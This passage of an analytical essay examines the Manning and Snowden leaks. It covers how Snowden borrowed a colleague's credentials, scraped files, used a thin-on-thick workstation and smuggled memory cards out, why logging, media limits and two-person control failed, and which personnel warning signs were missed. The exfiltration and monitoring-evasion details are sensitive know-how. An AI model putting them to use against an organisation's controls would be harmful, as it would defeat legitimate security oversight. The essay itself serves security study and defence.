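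In an online question-and-answer session in January 2014, Snowden wrote that the Reuters report was "simply wrong" (ABC News, *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords*, 2014). He added, "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers" (DW, *Snowden live chat*).

A few weeks later, the NSA gave Congress a more specific account in *Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), a memo to the House Judiciary Committee's staff directors. According to the memo, a civilian employee admitted to the FBI on 18 June 2013 that he had let Snowden use his certificate to reach classified information on NSANet, although he knew the agency had denied Snowden that access. Such a certificate is a digital identity card unlocked by a password. At Snowden's request, the man had typed the password at Snowden's computer.

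Bauman added that Snowden captured the password without the man's knowledge and so gained even greater access. The NSA revoked the man's clearance in November 2013, and he resigned in January 2014. The NSA also considered a member of the military and a contractor implicated. Both had lost access in August 2013, but Bauman did not explain what they had done. When the memo became public, TIME's *NSA Memo Says Snowden Tricked Colleague to Get Password* noted that it supported earlier reports, which Snowden had denied.

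The evidence that the man lent Snowden his certificate is fairly strong, since he was confessing to something that could end his career, and it did end it. The evidence that Snowden captured the man's password is weaker. The man did not know about it, so the NSA must have learned of it some other way, and Bauman gave no details. If Snowden did capture the password, his statement that he never stole one was false.

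The number of people involved is much less certain. The committee says only that he asked "several" co-workers, citing an NSA briefing from July 2013. Electrospaces treats this as confirmation of the Reuters report, but "several" suggests far fewer than 25. Snowden may have been right to reject the larger number while avoiding the question of the one colleague. His memoir does not discuss the accusation, which is strange if he had a good answer to it.

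### The full drive

At first Snowden kept what he gathered on his own network drive, where other administrators could see how much space he was using. In 2012 one of them noticed his drive held far more data than most employees' drives and asked what he was doing. Snowden said he was downloading system patches (software updates) for the NSA's networks.

The answer was believable because his duties included installing patches, and one he installed in June 2012 had crashed servers and cut off several NSA sites. The colleague seems to have accepted the answer, since the declassified text mentions no further questions and no report to the security office. This may be the same incident as the complaint about his storage quota in the memoir, although in that version he responded by starting to share documents.

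The NSA's network also had automatic alerts for abnormal traffic, but Snowden's downloads triggered none. The committee attributed this to his job, which already involved moving large amounts of data between SharePoint servers. Downloads of the same size from an analyst who normally opened a few reports a day might have stood out.

### The thin-on-thick workstation

Up to this point Snowden had only moved the documents from one place to another within the NSA's networks. In late August 2012 he asked for a "thin-on-thick" machine for his desk. He did not need special approval, because many people at NSA Hawaii had one.

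A thick client is an ordinary desktop computer with its own processor and hard drive. A thin client is little more than a screen and a keyboard. Its user works on a virtual computer, while a central server does the computing and stores the files. NSA Hawaii was switching from thick to thin clients to get uniform security settings and make sharing easier. But it had recently bought many ordinary desktops. To avoid wasting them, it set some up to run a virtual computer and serve as thin clients.

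| Setup | What is on the desk | Where the user's work runs |
|---|---|---|
| Thick client | A full desktop computer | On that computer |
| Thin client | A display and input devices | On a virtual computer on a central server |
| Thin-on-thick | A full desktop computer | On a virtual computer, which the desktop operates |

The committee calls this arrangement a loophole that Snowden exploited. He knew that the NSA logged everything users did on a thick client while it was connected to the network, and that the auditing system would alert security staff if he tried to take data off the network. The explanation of how the hybrid machine helped him avoid this is redacted. The committee found no evidence that the NSA had known about the vulnerability.

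A footnote near the redacted passage cites an NSA document titled "Purpose of Functioning CD-ROM and USB Drive", which suggests removable media were involved. Snowden's memoir also describes removable media, but the computer it describes seems slightly different. He writes that he found old Dell computers in a forgotten corner and moved files onto them "under the guise of compatibility testing", so he could search and sort the files without the usual monitoring.

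Electrospaces suggests one of these computers was the thin-on-thick machine. This is plausible, although the committee reported that Snowden requested a workstation for his desk rather than finding an abandoned one. He could also have used more than one computer.

Snowden says he copied the files onto mini and micro SD cards, the small memory cards used in phones and cameras. They contain so little metal that metal detectors are unlikely to pick them up, but one card could take up to eight hours to fill. He carried them past the guards in a sock, in his cheek or at the bottom of a pocket. He has neither confirmed nor denied the popular story that he hid one inside a Rubik's Cube. At home he moved everything to a single encrypted drive, which he left in the open on his desk.

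The declassified review does not confirm these details about the cards, but they fit the one point the committee and Snowden agree on, that he collected the files on the network first and took them out of the building later.

### July or August?

This order of events probably explains why official start dates differ. The committee dated the start of mass downloading to 12 July 2012. The Department of Defense Inspector General, in an August 2016 audit of the NSA's security improvements, dated the exfiltration from August 2012 to May 2013. Neither explains the difference, but downloading files to a drive inside the network is different from taking them off it, and Snowden asked for the thin-on-thick machine only in late August. Electrospaces, however, gives the committee's start date as about 1 August.

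The committee uses the date as evidence of motive. It points out that the downloads began a few weeks after managers reprimanded Snowden over an angry email exchange about the June patch. They also began eight months before the testimony to Congress by James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, that Snowden later called his "breaking point".

Snowden says the July downloads were part of moving files from Maryland to Hawaii, Marcy Wheeler reports on her blog, emptywheel. She adds that he was also fixing a template connected with Section 702 around that time, which might be how he got some of the surveillance documents. If Snowden is right, the downloads were routine work, and their timing is weak evidence of a link to the quarrel with his managers.

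The committee's point about Clapper holds even if the July date is wrong. Snowden writes in his memoir that he was already preparing his files in August 2012, and he first wrote to Greenwald that December, using the name "Cincinnatus". Clapper did not testify until March 2013, so his testimony may have strengthened Snowden's decision but cannot have been the reason he started.

### How carefully did he choose?

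The committee says Snowden took everything, while Snowden says he chose carefully. These accounts partly describe different stages. Tools like wget copy whatever is on the list, so the first collection was bound to be indiscriminate. Snowden says he then used the old computers to discard irrelevant files and those containing "legitimate secrets". He disputes the official count of what he took on similar grounds, saying in an interview quoted in Truthdig's *Surveillance, Spying Practices Have Brought U.S. to 'Brink of the Abyss'* that the NSA had counted every file he touched.

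Snowden seems to have sorted the archive. He arranged it in folders, and in his Hong Kong hotel room he was still organising it and writing glossaries of NSA abbreviations for the journalists. His memoir repeats his 2013 claim that he evaluated every document he disclosed, but the size of the archive is strong evidence against that.

Reading the roughly 50,000 documents Snowden unlocked for Poitras and Gellman would take about 830 hours at one minute each, or more than 100 eight-hour days. At five minutes each, it would take about two years of full-time work. Snowden had less than nine months between requesting the machine and leaving Hawaii, and he was employed throughout.

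Many of the documents were also hard to understand. Snowden writes that he would find a programme's name with no explanation of what it did, or a description of a capability with no sign of whether it existed yet. In April 2015 the comedian John Oliver asked him on television whether he had read every document. Snowden answered, "I do understand what I turned over," a weaker claim than having evaluated each one. He probably chose files by folder, programme or keyword and read only a fraction of them closely.

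### Booz Allen Hamilton and the last weeks

At the end of March 2013, Snowden started a new job at Booz Allen Hamilton, where he analysed foreign networks and hackers to help defend US military networks. He attended two weeks of training at NSA headquarters before starting work in Hawaii.

Snowden has given more than one reason for taking the job. In June 2013 he told the *South China Morning Post* that it gave him access to lists of the machines the NSA had hacked around the world. In the memoir he says he wanted to see how analysts chose their targets, especially how they used XKEYSCORE, a system for searching intercepted internet traffic. In Greenwald's account, Snowden took a pay cut to get the last set of files he thought he needed. These reasons are compatible, and in each he wanted material he could not get as an administrator.

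Besides documents about surveillance, Snowden obtained about 22,000 reports of its results, containing roughly 160,000 intercepted emails and instant messages. He gave them to Gellman, and the *Washington Post* reported in July 2014 that nine out of ten of the account holders were not the NSA's targets. The disclosure revealed how many bystanders the NSA's collection swept in, but it also gave a newspaper their private conversations. Snowden probably read no more than a small part of this material.

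The new job also made documents harder to remove, because his desk in the new building had no thin-on-thick workstation. The committee says he therefore drove about twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours to take the files out, and that nothing in his new job required him to go there. The declassified text does not explain how he could still use the old machine or say whether anyone questioned the visits.

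In May he prepared to leave. According to Electrospaces, *Harper's Magazine* reported in 2017 that on 10 May he mailed encrypted backup copies of the files to four people, including the journalist Jessica Bruder in New York and Trevor Timm of the Freedom of the Press Foundation. On 15 May he asked his supervisor for two weeks of unpaid leave for medical treatment on the mainland. He had already told the supervisor that he had epilepsy, so the request was not surprising.

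Four days later Snowden went to Honolulu airport with four laptops and several thumb drives full of NSA documents. He paid cash for a ticket to Tokyo, where he bought another to Hong Kong. He did not tell his girlfriend or his mother, who was visiting, where he was going.

Snowden's leave ended on Friday 31 May. Booz Allen started looking for him the following Monday, when he did not come back to work, and reported him to the NSA's Office of Security on Wednesday 5 June. The *Guardian* published its first story the same day. By then, Greenwald had held a full copy of the archive for two or three days.

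## Why did technical controls not stop either of them?

Both networks had strong defences against outsiders and kept detailed records of what insiders did, but they had little to stop an insider from copying files or to warn anyone during the copying.

Security controls serve three purposes. Prevention blocks an action, as a disabled USB port does. Detection alerts someone to an action in time to interrupt it. Reconstruction lets investigators work out afterwards who did what. A download log can help with both detection and reconstruction, but it helps with detection only if a person or program examines it before the files leave the building.

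In both cases there was time to detect the copying and intervene. Manning spent 13 days downloading the cables before she carried them out. Snowden began mass downloading about six weeks before he requested the workstation he used to remove files, and he stayed in Hawaii for almost nine months after the request.

The table compares the controls. Its entries for Hawaii come from the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and from officials who spoke to the broadcaster NPR for *Officials* (2013).

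| Control | Purpose | Manning in Iraq | Snowden in Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who can open a document | Prevention | None on the cables for SIPRNet users | Few on the shared intranet site; administrators could open colleagues' drives |
| Limits on software | Prevention | A written rule but no technical block | Scraping (bulk-download) tools available to administrators |
| Limits on removable media | Prevention | USB ports disabled, disc burners working | USB ports working on some computers |
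| Traffic alarms | Detection | None that reached anyone | Alerts in place, but his downloads triggered none |
| Activity logs | Reconstruction | Search, network and firewall logs, with gaps | Logs of every action on ordinary desktops |

### Logging and alerting

In Manning's case, logs existed, but nothing turned them into alerts. There was no rule describing a suspicious event, no program to check new records against such a rule, and no person to receive the result and act on it.

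The daily traffic totals that the Army's examiner, David Shaver, presented in court came from Centaur, a system that records which computers exchange data, when and how much. O'Brien reports that Shaver described it as part of an intrusion defence system, so its main purpose was to help catch outsiders. The brigade's own server logs were cruder. Captain Cherepko, who ran its networks, kept them only for troubleshooting and had never kept some of the logs investigators asked for, O'Brien records. The cable database could not detect unauthorised downloads, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in FCW's *WikiLeaks source exploited security flaw* (2010).

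At a March 2011 hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked how the military had missed more than a quarter of a million downloads in under two months when her credit card company could spot an odd charge almost instantly (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, 2012). A 2007 law she had co-written already required some auditing.

Thomas Ferguson, a senior intelligence official at the Defense Department, said that the department had started installing monitoring software in 2008. By the time of Manning's leak, the software was on about 40 per cent of systems in the continental United States and on none in the war zone, where the networks differed and each needed separate work. He added that the department had mostly worried about outside intruders.

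The missing software was fairly ordinary. In *Joint Statement for the Record*, Takai and Ferguson (2011) described an NSA program that took the audit records computers were already producing and reported questionable events to network operators. They expected it to be fairly cheap to add. Deciding which events are questionable is harder, and the credit card comparison understates the difficulty. Card fraud is usually the work of a stranger whose spending differs from the cardholder's. An insider, however, uses their own account, and heavy downloading may be part of their job. According to O'Brien, Shaver agreed under questioning that wget is a data-mining tool and that data mining is a key job for an intelligence analyst.

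The volume of data was also a poor sign of a leak in Manning's brigade. Her lawyers expected Cherepko to testify that he had once found 500 gigabytes of unauthorised material on a soldier's computer. According to Shaver's figures, 11.2 gigabytes passed between Manning's two laptops and the servers she copied from over three months. An alarm based on gigabytes might have flagged soldiers who stored films before it flagged Manning. Counting documents would have worked better, since no analyst can read 19,000 cables in a day.

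Even a well-designed volume alarm would have struggled to distinguish Snowden's theft from his work. Such an alarm compares activity with what is normal for the person or role, and part of his role was to move especially sensitive documents from the intranet to a more secure location. One official told NPR, "He was observed [moving documents], but it was his job." A threshold high enough to avoid flagging an administrator's legitimate transfers would also miss thefts of similar size, while a lower one would produce many false alarms.

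Snowden's downloads were more suspicious for where they went than for their size. His job was to move files between servers, but the unauthorised copies piled up on his own network drive. A rule that flagged large collections in personal storage could have caught this without anyone having to judge how much copying his job required. A fellow administrator noticed the full drive, and The New York Times' *Snowden Used Low-Cost Tool to Best N.S.A* (2014) reported that agency officials briefly challenged him but that he carried on scraping. He said the files were software patches, and opening a few would have shown whether this was true.

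Defense Department officials also argued that knowing about monitoring "creates deterrence of willful mischief" (FAS, 2012). It did not deter Snowden, who knew about the logging and worked around it. Logs are also a weak threat to someone who plans to identify himself, as Snowden did four days after the first story. But people whom monitoring deters do not become famous cases, so the Manning and Snowden leaks cannot show how well it works overall.

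### USB ports and disc burners

The Defense Department began restricting removable media in 2008, after someone brought a worm (a self-spreading malicious program) into its networks on a thumb drive, according to the technology site Motherboard. By the time Manning deployed, the thumb drives were gone but the disc burners remained. Removing the drives gave some protection against malicious software carried in from other computers, but almost none against someone copying documents out.

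Blocking one kind of removable media helps only if the remaining kinds are far too slow or too small for what the insider needs to copy. A CD holds about 700 megabytes, far less than a modern drive, but that was enough for nearly half a million compressed war reports.

The Defense Department had deliberately left disc burners enabled. "We took a risk," Ferguson told the senators. Many agencies in the United States had blocked such ways of copying data a decade or more earlier, but in the war zone the priority was to move data quickly between networks and to coalition partners, and the department accepted the risk because the users had clearances. The NSA had less excuse for still having working USB ports on some of its computers in June 2013, three years after Manning's arrest.

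Searching people at the exit is a weaker substitute. Toxen's *The NSA and Snowden* (2014), a critique by a computer security writer, argues that a one-minute scan with a handheld metal detector would have found any flash memory device. Toxen assumed that Snowden used a USB stick, but Snowden says he used tiny memory cards, which a guard could easily have missed.

### Who watches the administrator?

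Networks enforce need-to-know with lists of permitted users, but administrators have to be able to change these lists, move files, restore backups and repair other people's accounts. An administrator who is not on a list can therefore often get in anyway, by changing the list or by going around it, as Snowden did with his colleagues' drives.

Snowden's administrator rights explain less of the leak than one might expect. Officials told NPR that the documents he leaked had all been in a file-sharing area of the NSA's intranet, which anyone with a Top Secret clearance for compartmented intelligence could open. SBS's *Comment* also says that his clearance, not his job as an administrator, let him take so much. The House committee, however, found that he borrowed colleagues' credentials to reach information he could not open himself. Both accounts are probably right about different documents.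 If so, an ordinary analyst could have read much of the archive, and stricter control of administrators would have protected only the rest. The administrator job helped Snowden less by giving him access than by giving him bulk-download tools and a reason to be moving files.

Manning had no administrator's rights and did not need them, because nobody had applied need-to-know to the cables on SIPRNet. At the Senate hearing, Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, said the agency that received the cables was responsible for deciding which of its people saw them. Ferguson said the owner of each SIPRNet site decided who could use it. Under these two rules, each department could believe the other was responsible for restricting access to the cables.

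Restricting access by role would have helped only partly. Takai and Ferguson warned that it could keep a financial analyst away from intelligence reports, but that a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data". Manning was an all-source analyst, so sensible role restrictions might have blocked her access to the cables on Iceland but not to the Iraq war logs.

Toxen recommends splitting administrators' work between two people. One queues a change, such as a new account, and it takes effect only when the second, who cannot start requests, approves it. Toxen would also encrypt highly classified files so that administrators could move them but not read them. Encryption would have protected restricted files but done less for the shared intranet area, which Snowden's clearance allowed him to read.

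An agency cannot supervise people with special rights unless it knows who they are, and the NSA did not know, according to Motherboard's account of the Defense Department Inspector General's audit. Officials had tracked privileged users in a spreadsheet that they could no longer produce. Their manually kept list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before the breach.

### Would three simple measures have been enough?

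The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence said three "relatively simple changes" would have "dramatically reduced" what Snowden could remove or "stopped him altogether". They were automatically detecting malicious use of scraping tools, physically disabling removable media for staff who did not need it for work, and requiring two-person control of transfers to removable media. The committee's declassified review does not estimate how much each change would have achieved. The claim is also hard to disprove because it covers both a large reduction and a complete stop.

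Of the three controls, detecting scraping would have been the least certain to stop Snowden. Administrators had wget for legitimate work, so an alert on every use would mostly have caught routine jobs. A better rule would have flagged unusual patterns, such as a script requesting every page of an internal site in order. Investigators thought the copying should have been easy to detect, according to the version of the *New York Times* report in The Durango Herald. But an alert would only have started an inquiry, which might have ended with Snowden's boss, who Snowden says had approved his document-collecting project.

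Alerting on scraping tools looks more useful against Manning. Wget had no approved use on her brigade's network, so any use of it was suspicious, and it could be identified from the State Department's server logs. An alert on 7 March 2010, when she first used it, would have come three weeks before she started copying the main body of cables. However, such alerts would have missed the war logs, which she exported from the databases without a scraping tool. A more careful leaker could also write a new tool or disguise an old one.

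Toxen also recommends limiting how fast anyone can download, which does not depend on recognising the tool. An analyst who opened one cable a minute for a twelve-hour shift would open 720, far more than anyone could study. With a limit of 720 a day, Manning would have needed almost a year to copy the quarter of a million cables she took in 13 days. Staff with a legitimate need for bulk copies, including administrators copying files over slow links, would have had to ask for an exception. A patient, selective insider could still have copied documents.

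The effect of disabling removable media depends on who is considered to need it for work. The committee describes Snowden transferring data between servers over the network, which would not require a drive, but Toxen describes him carrying data between computers on thumb drives, which would have exempted him from the rule. The rule would have worked best in his last weeks, when he had changed jobs and no longer had a work reason to use removable media at his old desk. The committee was also right to specify *physically* disabling the hardware, because an administrator may be able to reverse a software setting.

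Manning's section needed discs for its work, so somebody there would have kept a burner. Such needs were typical of the war zones. By March 2011 the Defense Department had disabled writing to removable media on all but about 12 per cent of SIPRNet machines, and most of the exceptions were in deployed areas. One supervised burner for the whole section would still have been a large improvement on one at every desk, though analysts would have had to wait whenever they needed a disc. Under either arrangement a person could have photographed a screen, but taking 250,000 documents that way would have been slow.

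Two-person control is a rule that a sensitive action needs two authorised people. In the NSA's version they must have similar roles, CIO reported, which makes sense because the second person has to understand what the first is doing. In its simplest form the second person watches. Toxen proposes a stronger form based on public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a file with a person's public key but only that person's private key can open it:

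1. A special program is the only software that can write to the drive. It locks the files with a second administrator's public key and refuses to use the sender's own.
2. The sender carries the drive to the other computer and loads the locked files.
3. The second administrator unlocks them there.

If the sender takes the drive home, the files on it are unreadable. The people who make transfers must also not have administrator rights on either computer, or they could get around the program.

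Requiring a second person to approve transfers would probably have been the most effective measure against Snowden, because it would have applied however he found the files and whatever excuse he had for collecting them. He would have needed to deceive or recruit a colleague, but that was possible. At least one colleague had already lent him his credentials, and someone who does that may also approve a transfer without looking. The rule would also have had to cover every route off the network, including a weakness in the thin-on-thick workstations that the NSA apparently did not know about.

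Repeated transfers make discovery more likely. If a careless reviewer approves nine out of ten improper transfers, and each review is independent, the chance that ten in a row get through is 0.9^10, about 35 per cent. But a friendly colleague who approves the first will probably approve the rest, and a bulk leaker may need only one transfer.

Toxen estimates that two-person control would cost about 1 per cent of the NSA's payroll, for 1,000 extra administrators in a workforce of roughly 80,000. The estimate leaves out the time people spend waiting for each other. Ferguson told the senators that shared kiosks with a two-person rule let troops work as fast as before, but he gave no measurements, and his department had an interest in saying so.

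The war logs are the hardest case for two-person control, because a second analyst would have had no reason to object to burning a backup of reports that the section used every day. To stop the disc from leaving the building, the section would have had to lock up its discs and count them. The war logs made up about two-thirds of the records in the four main collections Manning took, so a scraping alarm and a second signature could both have worked as designed and still missed most of those records.

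## What warning signs were missed?

The people who decided whether Manning should have access at all had the remaining chance to protect the war logs. Her supervisors saw that she was in severe distress and wrote much of it down, but they kept her at her desk because they were short of analysts. Snowden's CIA managers also recorded trouble with him, but they made their entry in a shared database just after the NSA had checked it, and a later background investigation never asked the CIA about him. It is less obvious that either history pointed to a leak at the time, though both look damning now.

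### Manning before the deployment

In late 2010 the Secretary of the Army ordered Lieutenant General Robert Caslen to find out how the Army had selected, trained and supervised Manning. His six-member team held scores of interviews, according to O'Brien (2012), in *Investigations*. Anonymous officials described his main findings to reporters early in 2011. More detail came out in testimony, much of it in August 2013, when Manning's lawyers were seeking a shorter sentence and wanted to stress the Army's failures. Some witnesses also had their own conduct to defend.

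The trouble began at Fort Drum, the brigade's base in New York, where Manning missed a morning formation in about May 2009. When her team leader, Specialist Jihrleah Showman, told her to report early for a couple of weeks, Manning screamed and swung her arms until the section's senior sergeant, Paul Adkins, approached. Manning later told Showman and Adkins that she felt people were listening to her conversations and watching her every move.

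Showman testified in December 2011, according to the hearing record O'Brien published, that she told Adkins that Manning was a threat to herself and others, should not do classified work and should not deploy. She also asked for a command-directed referral, in which the mental health service reports back to the soldier's commander, unlike in a self-referral. Showman said this referral never happened, although The Washington Times (2013), working from court records, reported that supervisors sent Manning to therapy that August.

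Kyle Balonek, then a staff sergeant, gave a second warning. According to the defence's summary of his expected testimony, he told Adkins in June or July 2009 that Manning's emotional difficulties made her unsuited to military service, and he raised the matter every month afterwards.

A mental health specialist at Fort Drum also recommended against deploying Manning, an official familiar with Caslen's investigation told the *Washington Post* (Jaffe and Nakashima, *Specialist Advised Not to Deploy Bradley Manning*). Her commanders had the final decision. Other officials told the McClatchy newspapers that the commanders needed her skills and hoped to deal with her discipline problems after she deployed. In Iraq, each commander assumed that somebody else was doing so.

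Prosecutors defended the decision, saying that sending a soldier with such problems was not unusual at the time and was a sign of progress against the stigma around mental health, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Sergeant Skewered on Pic of Manning in Women's Wear*. This argument has some merit, since soldiers would avoid therapists if seeing one automatically ended a deployment. But it does not address a specialist's advice against sending this particular soldier.

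### Manning in Iraq

The outbursts continued at Forward Operating Base Hammer. The table sets the main incidents against the progress of the leak.

| Date | What supervisors saw | What they did | What Manning had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2009 | She overturned a table of computers and moved towards a weapons rack | Restrained her, then let her go on working | Searched for WikiLeaks; about to copy the war logs, or just starting |
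| 24 April 2010 | An email to Adkins about her gender identity | Adkins wrote a memo and kept the email to himself | Sent nearly everything WikiLeaks later published |
| 7 May 2010 | She was curled up on the floor with a knife beside her | Adkins talked to her and sent her back to work | Downloaded a further batch of cables |
| 8 May 2010 | She punched Showman | Removed her from the secure room | The same |

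In the December incident, a sergeant was counselling Manning about lateness when she tipped the table over. Warrant Officer Joshua Ehresman testified that he thought she was heading for the weapons, so he pinned her arms and sat her on a bench until she calmed down, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Showman knew of no punishment for it. Manning's lawyer said Adkins disabled her rifle that month. Adkins therefore considered her too unstable to have a working weapon but left her with access to several hundred thousand classified records.

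This warning could have made the most difference. If the Army had suspended Manning's accounts straight after the incident, it would probably have prevented the whole leak, because she did not carry the war logs out of the building until 8 January. The incidents that received the most attention at her trial happened in April and May, after she had taken the documents.

On 26 April Adkins wrote a memo "for the record" but did not address it to any superior. He noted that Manning stopped in mid-sentence and stared blankly when people spoke to her, and that this was getting worse. He had also written to a military therapist about her instability. An official told Jaffe and Nakashima that Adkins's memos and records were "no replacement for positive leadership".

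On 7 May Adkins found Manning on the floor. She had carved the words "I want" into a chair. They talked for nearly an hour, and he sent her back to her shift. "I wrongly assessed that he was stable enough," Adkins testified, according to Courthouse News. A few hours later Manning hit Showman. Showman dated Manning's removal from the secure room to about 9 May, but she also said the punch came soon after midnight on the night of the 7th, which makes it 8 May.

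The Army demoted Manning by one rank for the assault. The Washington Times found no sign in the public record that anyone tried to revoke her clearance before her arrest.

### The report nobody filed

The Army had a procedure for such cases. A commander writes a derogatory information report, or "derog", describing what a person did and recommending whether they should keep their clearance. The brigade then passes the report to its division, where someone outside the unit can judge it.

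Several people could have started one of these reports. Balonek held a security post that included this duty, but the defence said he never carried out the post's duties. Showman was acting security manager for a time. She testified that everything went through Adkins and that the section kept incidents internal. In February 2010, Captain Steven Lim replaced Major Cliff Clausen as officer in charge. Showman had barely seen Clausen outside his office.

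Adkins said he chose not to file a report because he needed Manning to assess intelligence on Shia militants, Seed Daily reported. She was one of his two Shia analysts. Replacing her would have meant moving Balonek to the night shift, which he estimated would have cut the unit's ability to assess its biggest threat by a third, according to *Supervisor's failure to help Bradley Manning; more unit witnesses* (Fuller, 2013). Adkins admitted that her conduct should ideally have kept her from classified work, Global News reported.

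His choice was understandable, though harder to defend. Losing an analyst was certain to affect his own section the next day, while a leak seemed unlikely and would mostly harm other people. A supervisor in that position will usually keep the analyst, which is a good reason to give the decision to someone who doesn't have to fill the shift.

### Her mental health and gender identity

Manning's email of 24 April had the subject line "My problem". She described years of distress over her gender identity and attached a photograph of herself in a wig and lipstick. The military barred transgender people from serving, and "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" required gay soldiers to hide their sexuality. Courthouse News judged that she would almost certainly have lost her clearance and her career if the email had circulated.

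These rules made it harder for anyone to help Manning. Showman testified that Manning feared what the mental health service would find out, because the Army would then discharge her. Adkins said he kept the email back partly because he feared staff would pass the photograph around. He forwarded it to Lim only in November, months after Manning's arrest. Lim told Adkins he should have removed her from the secure room at once.

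Neither Manning's distress nor her gender identity explains the leak. Many soldiers have breakdowns or hide their gender identity and never leak a classified document. Her lawyer, David Coombs, told the court that he raised her personal difficulties "not to excuse" her conduct, according to the Bradley Manning Support Network's *Govt. calls for 60 years; defense argues for Bradley's life*. HuffPost described him as trying to show that the chain of command had failed, but without treating her claim to be a whistleblower as a mere symptom of those difficulties.

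Accounts of Manning's warning signs often mix her violent behavior with details that had no bearing on whether she would keep secrets. The Washington Times list of incidents includes the overturned table and the punch, but also a fairy wand on her desk and two days on leave living as a woman. The violence was a reason to take her out of a room full of weapons and secrets.

### Who was disciplined

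The Army said in December 2011 that it had taken "appropriate action" against 15 people named in Caslen's report, but it declined to identify them. Testimony revealed three of the names. The Army reprimanded Adkins and demoted him from master sergeant to sergeant first class. It admonished Lim by letter in March 2011 for not knowing how Adkins handled soldiers, and Lim replied that Adkins had never told him about the email. It also took action against Captain Cherepko over the uncertified network.

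According to Jaffe and Nakashima, Caslen also found that Manning's company commander should have acted more decisively, but Caslen did not fault the Army for recruiting her or granting her a clearance.

### Snowden's record at the CIA

Manning's supervisors knew about her troubles but did not report them outside the section. In Snowden's case, one agency recorded the problems, and another hired him without seeing that record. The details about Snowden come from the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which based them mostly on personnel records from before the leak.

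The only unfavourable item in Snowden's first clearance investigation, in 2005, came from a woman who knew him and advised against giving him access to classified information. A counsellor he had seen recommended him without reservation, and he passed a polygraph (lie-detector) test.

The CIA sent Snowden to a post in Europe in March 2007. His supervisor there called him energetic and skilled with Microsoft systems, but immature and resistant to advice. When the agency turned him down for a more senior job, he emailed very senior officers to question the selection board's judgment. He altered the font in the software used for his performance review, and the head of the CIA's technical officers in Europe called him in to discuss it. Between October 2007 and April 2008, his supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour.

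In September 2008 Snowden asked to end the posting early. The CIA refused, but he flew to Washington anyway for medical appointments, and his supervisors recommended that he not come back. By early 2009 he was looking for a job with an NSA contractor.

### The database check

Intelligence agencies share a database of clearances called Scattered Castles. An agency that wants to give someone access can look there for problems that another agency has recorded. In Snowden's case the check came too early:

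- 25 March 2009: Perot Systems, a contractor that Dell bought later that year, sponsors him for a job at the NSA.
- 31 March: NSA security staff look him up in Scattered Castles and find nothing unfavourable.
- 7 April: the NSA approves his access.
- About three weeks after the check: the CIA's entry appears in his record.

Officials blacked out the content of the entry before releasing the review. According to an unredacted footnote, an alert function in the database "has since been fixed", so the system probably should have notified the NSA of the change but didn't. The committee did not know whether the NSA would have treated Snowden differently if it had seen the entry.

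In September 2010 Dell tried to move Snowden to a job supporting the CIA's computers, but the CIA refused him access because of the entry. Dell put him on leave for three months and then found him a job on a CIA contract that required no clearance. Each agency controls access to its own systems, so the CIA could reject him while the NSA still considered him acceptable. Dell had direct evidence that the agencies disagreed about him, yet in early 2012 Snowden returned to NSA work as a Dell systems administrator in Hawaii.

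### The reinvestigation and the polygraph

At the time, people with clearances had a new background investigation every few years, a system the government has since moved to replace with continuous checks. Snowden's investigation was due in the autumn of 2010. A contractor, U.S. Information Services, finished it in May 2011 and reported nothing unfavourable.

The National Counterintelligence Executive, which coordinates American work against foreign spies, reviewed Snowden's background investigation in August 2013, two months after the first stories, and judged it "incomplete". The investigators had not tried to verify that he had worked for the CIA or to speak to his supervisors there. They had not checked his account of a past security violation, which he had reported himself. The only character references they used were the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

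The reviewers had the benefit of hindsight, which can make any file look incomplete, but contacting a previous employer is a basic step in any background check. It would have led the investigators to the supervisor who had recorded the six counselling sessions, and probably to the CIA's entry as well.

Before going to Hawaii in 2012, Snowden took another polygraph. The result was inconclusive, and NSA security staff gathered no further information. He then passed a second test. This is weak evidence of a missed sign. He began mass downloading several months later, by the committee's dates, so there may have been nothing to detect when he was tested.

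Snowden next inflated his résumé. Applying to the NSA's hacking unit in June 2012, he called himself a "Senior Advisor", though he was a systems administrator. He also wrote that he had graduated from "Maryland High School", though he had dropped out of high school in his second year. The committee says he never earned an equivalent qualification, but concedes in a footnote that one of his associates claims to have seen official records showing that he earned one in 2004. The unit offered him a job, so it either didn't check the résumé or didn't object to the false claims.

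The memories of Snowden's colleagues are also weaker evidence of missed warning signs than they seem in hindsight. One colleague from an earlier posting recalled him looking for information about the Iraq war that he did not need for his job. A co-worker in Hawaii heard him defend Manning, but also said that he did not believe the NSA was violating Americans' privacy and had no qualms about the legality of its work. An investigator who interviewed this co-worker in 2012 might well have been reassured. Snowden apologised within days for the angry email exchange that June, and the manager accepted his apology.

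### Hindsight

At Manning's sentencing hearing, Lillian Smith, an expert for the defence, listed 15 "red flags" that should have made Manning's superiors question her clearance, the first from her training in 2008. Smith found them by reading the investigations into Manning, who had already been convicted of leaking. Such a search will nearly always find something, because it looks for trouble in one person's file. To judge how well a flag predicts leaking, one also has to count the soldiers who had the same flag and leaked nothing.

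Captain Fulton, one of the section's officers, defended the supervisors at the pretrial hearing by saying "we can't supervise everyone every second of the day", eWeek reported. This is a fair answer to the charge that they should have foreseen the leak, but a poor one for the overturned table, because noticing that didn't require constant supervision.

An example with invented numbers shows why leaks are so hard to foresee. Suppose 1,000,000 people hold clearances and 10 of them would leak documents in bulk. A screening programme catches 90 per cent of the leakers and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else.

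| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would leak in bulk | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Would not | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |
| All | about 10,009 | about 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged person is a leaker is 9 ÷ 10,009, or about 1 in 1,100. Bayes' rule gives the same result. It multiplies the odds before the test, about 1 to 100,000, by the catch rate divided by the false-flag rate. That ratio is 90 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 90, so the odds after a flag are about 1 to 1,100.

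If each inquiry took 20 hours, investigating everyone flagged would take about 200,000 hours, a year's work for 100 investigators. If the agencies instead put everyone flagged on leave for three months, as Dell did with Snowden, they would lose about 2,500 person-years of work to stop nine people.

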